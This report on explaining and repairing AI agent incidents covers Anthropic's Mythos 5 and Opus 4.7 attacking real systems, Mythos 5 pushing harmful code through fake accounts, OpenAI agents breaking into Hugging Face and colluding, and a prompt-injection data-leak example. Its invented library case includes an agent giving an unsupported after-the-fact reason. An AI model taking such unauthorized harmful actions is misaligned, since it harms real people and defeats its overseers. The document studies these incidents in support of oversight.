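The three models did similar kinds of harm, but different edits stopped them.

| Model | What it said about its target | Edit with little or no effect | Edit that stopped it |
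|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Strong signs that the system was real | Flat statement that the host was real |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | Neutral sentence at the start of its reasoning | Sentence there saying the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Record showing a business several years old | Operator's note prohibiting access |

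The test software shut down the target of the internal research model, which is roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model then used about 50,000 tokens to investigate whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Fresh instances judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, but the comparison covers only the period when the model was actively considering the question. Unlike Mythos 5, the model always acknowledged at least some bias when questioned.

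In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself when it recognized a real company. The September experiments gave less reason for encouragement. When the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping it, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

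The model was much more likely to give up when its instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty. With those instructions, it always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In 89% of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had authorization. When the investigators asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none. Evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, which was about 67% of the time instead of 69%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An operator's note cut the rate to zero. This model had no false belief about simulation, so such a belief cannot explain all three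 incidents.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It has studied this one less closely. The model had tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also searched the training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms of it, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. If the rewards had directly encouraged this habit, it should have become more common. However, it is unclear how closely these mild forms relate to the incident.

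Some training tasks on simulated websites came closer. Flaws in the tasks sometimes made the intended solution unavailable, and the model guessed passwords or made up data, reasoning correctly that the website was not real. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and became rarer as training went on. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would explain why Mythos 5 settled on this belief, but not why it considered harmful acts acceptable when it had doubts.

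The most concrete finding is that Anthropic left a few tasks it had built out of the released model's training. These tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the one without, which employees found much more usable. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

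To test the effect on biased reasoning, it took a copy of the model from the middle of training and continued training it on a broader set of such tasks. A grading model scored the results in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The copy's average score improved from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

The experiment is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but weaker evidence that leaving out the original tasks caused the incident, because it used a wider range of tasks than the company had at the time. The released version also differed in that its rewards penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Most of the older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning, so the score does not explain why Mythos 5's incident was the most severe. No one has shown that any single change to training would have prevented the harm, though isolating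 the test from the internet would have.

### Checks from outside the company

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The September explanation came before that review, so it was the company's account of its own model.

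The UK's AISI had reason to examine the same model after a separate incident in late July, when it gave Mythos 5 another capture-the-flag exercise, this time deliberately with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a stranger's open-source project and unsuccessfully used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

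Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This supports the September explanation more directly than the edited certificates do, because the model acknowledged that real people would be harmed, not just that a system might be real.

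The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the model's invalid justifications never led it to conclude that a target was real. Random errors would sometimes have led to that conclusion, so this points to a bias. It does not show that the bias served the task, because a habit of assuming simulation, learned in training, would produce the same pattern.

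The two investigations differ on how much a warning helps. AISI edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the share of runs in which the model launched the attack from 83% to 13% by adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Timing may therefore explain part of the disagreement, though the wording of the edits also differed.

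They also disagree about why newer models do better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Simulated tests cannot easily resolve the disagreement, because whenever a model did severe harm in Anthropic's simulation, it had first reasoned, correctly, that the systems or the people were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

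## Using explanations to repair systems and report incidents

Anthropic's two explanations of the Mythos 5 incident call for different repairs. If the model attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, the company could prevent a repeat by isolating its tests from the internet. If the model reasons recklessly, it could also do harm outside a test, and the company would have to change the model's training. An operator therefore needs to explain an incident well enough to choose a repair, and may also have to give that explanation to users, regulators or outside investigators.

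### Matching the repair to the cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training data or a missing filter), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request). In their example, an agent reads hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The company using the agent could block that page to prevent an exact repeat. The developer could add a filter that catches such instructions, which would also help against other pages.

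The table lists repairs for causes that came up in earlier cases.

| Cause | Repair | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty server configuration | Undo the change | Nothing in the model itself |
| A line in the system prompt | Remove or reword it | The model's tendency to overreact to such lines |
| Conflicting instructions | State which one has priority | Conflicts that nobody has noticed |
| An agent with too much access | Limit its permissions or require approval | The behavior that made the access dangerous |
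| A reward or a batch of training data | Remove it and retrain | The habit, in models already in use |

Retraining is slow, so developers often suppress the behavior first, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to mention goblins. Such a repair can work even if the explanation is wrong. For example, the electricity company could stop its chatbot's Portuguese replies by adding "always answer in English" to the prompt, without learning about the address or the mistranslated batch.

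### Trying to correct errors from the inside

Tools that read activations could make a quicker repair possible. If a model represents the right answer internally but gives the wrong one, steering might correct its output without retraining. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on medical triage, where a model has to recognize which patients need urgent help.

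One study used 400 short cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real patients' messages. Physicians judged that 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, detected 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 (35%). Yet a simple classifier trained on Qwen's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

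The researchers then tried four methods of turning this internal signal into better answers. In Steerling, they changed the strength of concepts related to the hazard. In Qwen, they set 20 SAE features to the levels typical of detected hazards. The other two methods, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", both added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards, at neighboring layers. The table gives the best result for each method, with random concepts for comparison. The figures for concepts cover only the physician's cases.

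| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness vector | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering did no better than disturbing the model at random. Changing the SAE features had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but changing random features also had no effect, so the intervention may have been too weak. Activation patching and the truthfulness vector helped only at high strength. At the standard strength, each lost as many detections as it gained.

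Even the best of these results would be a poor repair for a rare anomaly. Let *e* be the original error rate, *c* the share of errors that the repair corrects, and *d* the share of correct answers that it spoils:

new error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

The truthfulness vector lowers Qwen's error rate on hazards from 55% to about 44%. But if the same method corrected 24% of errors and spoiled 6% of correct answers in a system with a 1% error rate, it would raise that rate to 6.7%. Basu and colleagues suggest instead using the classifier as a monitor that flags doubtful cases for a person to review.

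The study probably exaggerates the gap between what Qwen represents and what it answers. A program searched each reply for keywords to decide whether Qwen had detected the hazard, and it missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 missed hazards were grading errors. Basu and colleagues point out that the flaw affects replies with and without steering equally. But they also used the faulty grades to compute the steering directions, so those directions may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

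The classifier's AUROC of 0.982 may partly reflect writing style, because the physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that recognized only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The experiment still shows that a feature or direction that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones may be of little use for correcting them.

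### Whether explanations help people find faults

Most repairs depend on a person reading an explanation and noticing what is wrong, and more information does not always help them do this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. When the model used few features, participants who could see how it calculated its estimates were better at predicting them. But participants who could see the calculations were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

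Explanations are also least helpful when people don't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals they had added to the pictures. They tested attribution scores, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples. None of the three reliably revealed a signal that the user did not already suspect, and they were especially unreliable when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution scores sometimes pointed to an irrelevant signal that the model did not use.

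Language models can explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. People who read a model's explanations worked faster than people who used a search engine, and were about as accurate overall. But they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing people an argument for and an argument against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but they still did not clearly outperform people who used a search engine.

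In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Engineers investigating an incident have more time and expertise than these participants, who were judging answers. Still, the results suggest that an explanation should link each claim to a log entry or an experiment so that readers can check it, and should present the strongest rival explanation alongside the preferred one. An editor who removes contradictions from an agent's account also removes one of the few cues that helped people notice wrong answers.

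### What the law requires

The main European and Californian rules differ in whether a company has to find a cause or only describe what happened.

| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A report of a serious incident, followed by an investigation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations that use such systems to make decisions about people | A description of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
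| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models that have signed it | A root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained general-purpose models | A short description of a critical safety incident |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after learning of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The link concerns only whether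 the system contributed to the harm, and the investigation that follows examines why the system behaved as it did. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a hurried repair could break the law as well as destroy evidence.

Incident reports under the EU AI Act are meant to give authorities early warning, hold providers accountable and prompt timely corrections, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template before the reporting rules took effect.

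It is unclear whether any provider has to comply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk" AI systems* lists Article 73 as applying to AI in products such as medical devices since August 2, 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that systems already on the market by those dates will generally fall under the law only if their design changes significantly.

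**Article 86** lets a person ask for an explanation if an organization used a high-risk system to make a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The postponement affects this right too, because the right covers only uses such as hiring and credit, which do not count as high-risk until December 2027. A bank could probably comply by stating that a system scored the application and that low income weighed most heavily. It would not have to find out what happened inside the model. The right would not apply to an unusual output that led to no decision about a person.

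Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet this duty. Developers who follow it must provide a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Ezell and colleagues, who examined a draft in 2025, noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on. A developer could present a model's chain of thought as the cause, as Anthropic did in July 2026, or run experiments before naming a cause.

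California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or inform an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to identify a cause.

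The definition is narrow. It covers tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The PocketOS deletion would not qualify. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that he wants to make it mandatory.

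### Access for outside investigators

A company that investigates its own model has a stake in the answer, and outsiders usually lack the means to check it. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed independent investigations in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (listed in METR's *Updates*). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first is about the behavior: which models took part and under what conditions, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about the cause: whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably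 address it.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining models without parts of their data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

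METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. The company first invited three researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things, and how training had produced the behavior.

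The researchers could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore could not run the kind of experiments that later changed Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5. For example, Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had received impossible tasks, which drove them to look for ways to cheat. That is a plausible cause, but testing it would require giving the same model solvable tasks and measuring how often it cheated. One researcher also mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. Investigating this was outside the agreed scope.

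Another obstacle was the amount of material: about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The team used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them, and the model produced well over a thousand pages. The same model had also run about 5% of the agents. In its analysis, it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the researchers warn that their account may be too charitable to the agents. Wijk told reporters that the analysis was "very credulous", a weakness that people also showed when they read fluent explanations.

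OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One noted gap concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which an outsider would need to know to look for a cause in training.

Some of the criticism came from people close to the work. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, argued that nuclear and aviation companies also have trade secrets but still give investigators access. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers,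 said their view of the incident changed a lot over the six days. They learned how the agents had organized themselves only on the last day, so a report written after the original two days would have missed it.

OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent, and Wijk and colleagues also praised it. It gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. The objection is that OpenAI chose what the outsiders could investigate.

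In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the terms. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo's staff speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have access comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions, including access to training code. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism is based largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors had published.

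The law could eventually give investigators access without an invitation. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, can question staff, appoint independent experts, and order companies to keep data, explain their AI systems and provide access to them. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The powers are for checking compliance with the AI Act, and inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so the AI Office would not automatically be able to investigate an incident at a San Francisco laboratory.

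### A model incident report

Readers can judge an explanation more easily if the report separates evidence from interpretation. Ezell and colleagues do this for EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, and suggest that reports include logs with private details removed. The following report describes an invented incident at a city library.

**Incident.** On the night of March 3, the library's AI agent canceled 212 reservations for books that readers were still waiting for. Staff restored them from a backup the next morning.

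**Observed.** At 2:10 a.m. the agent opened a note with the instruction "clear holds older than 7 days". It then canceled 38 expired reservations and 212 active ones. In its chain of thought, the agent treated the note as covering both. A librarian had added the note on March 2. The change log shows no other change to the model, prompt or settings that week.

Investigators restarted the agent from its saved state just before it opened the note, using a copy of the database. The agent canceled active reservations in 62 of 100 runs. When they changed "holds" to "expired holds" in the note, it did so in 3 of 100, a drop of 59 percentage points (±10). With the original note, the previous version of the model canceled active reservations in 55 of 100 runs, and the difference from 62 could be due to chance.

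We infer that the wording of the note was the main cause. The agent probably misread the note, but its chain of thought is the only direct evidence of this. A limit on cancellations would probably have reduced the damage, though nobody has tested one.

The library has reworded the note, but the clearer wording did not prevent every error, so its software now requires a librarian's approval before the agent cancels more than 20 reservations at a time.

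Investigators do not know why the agent still canceled active reservations in three runs with the clearer note, or whether other notes could have the same effect. They had no access to the training data, so they cannot say why the model acts on an ambiguous instruction without asking. The agent later told a librarian that it had wanted to free up shelf space. Nothing in the log supports this, and the investigators did not treat it as evidence.
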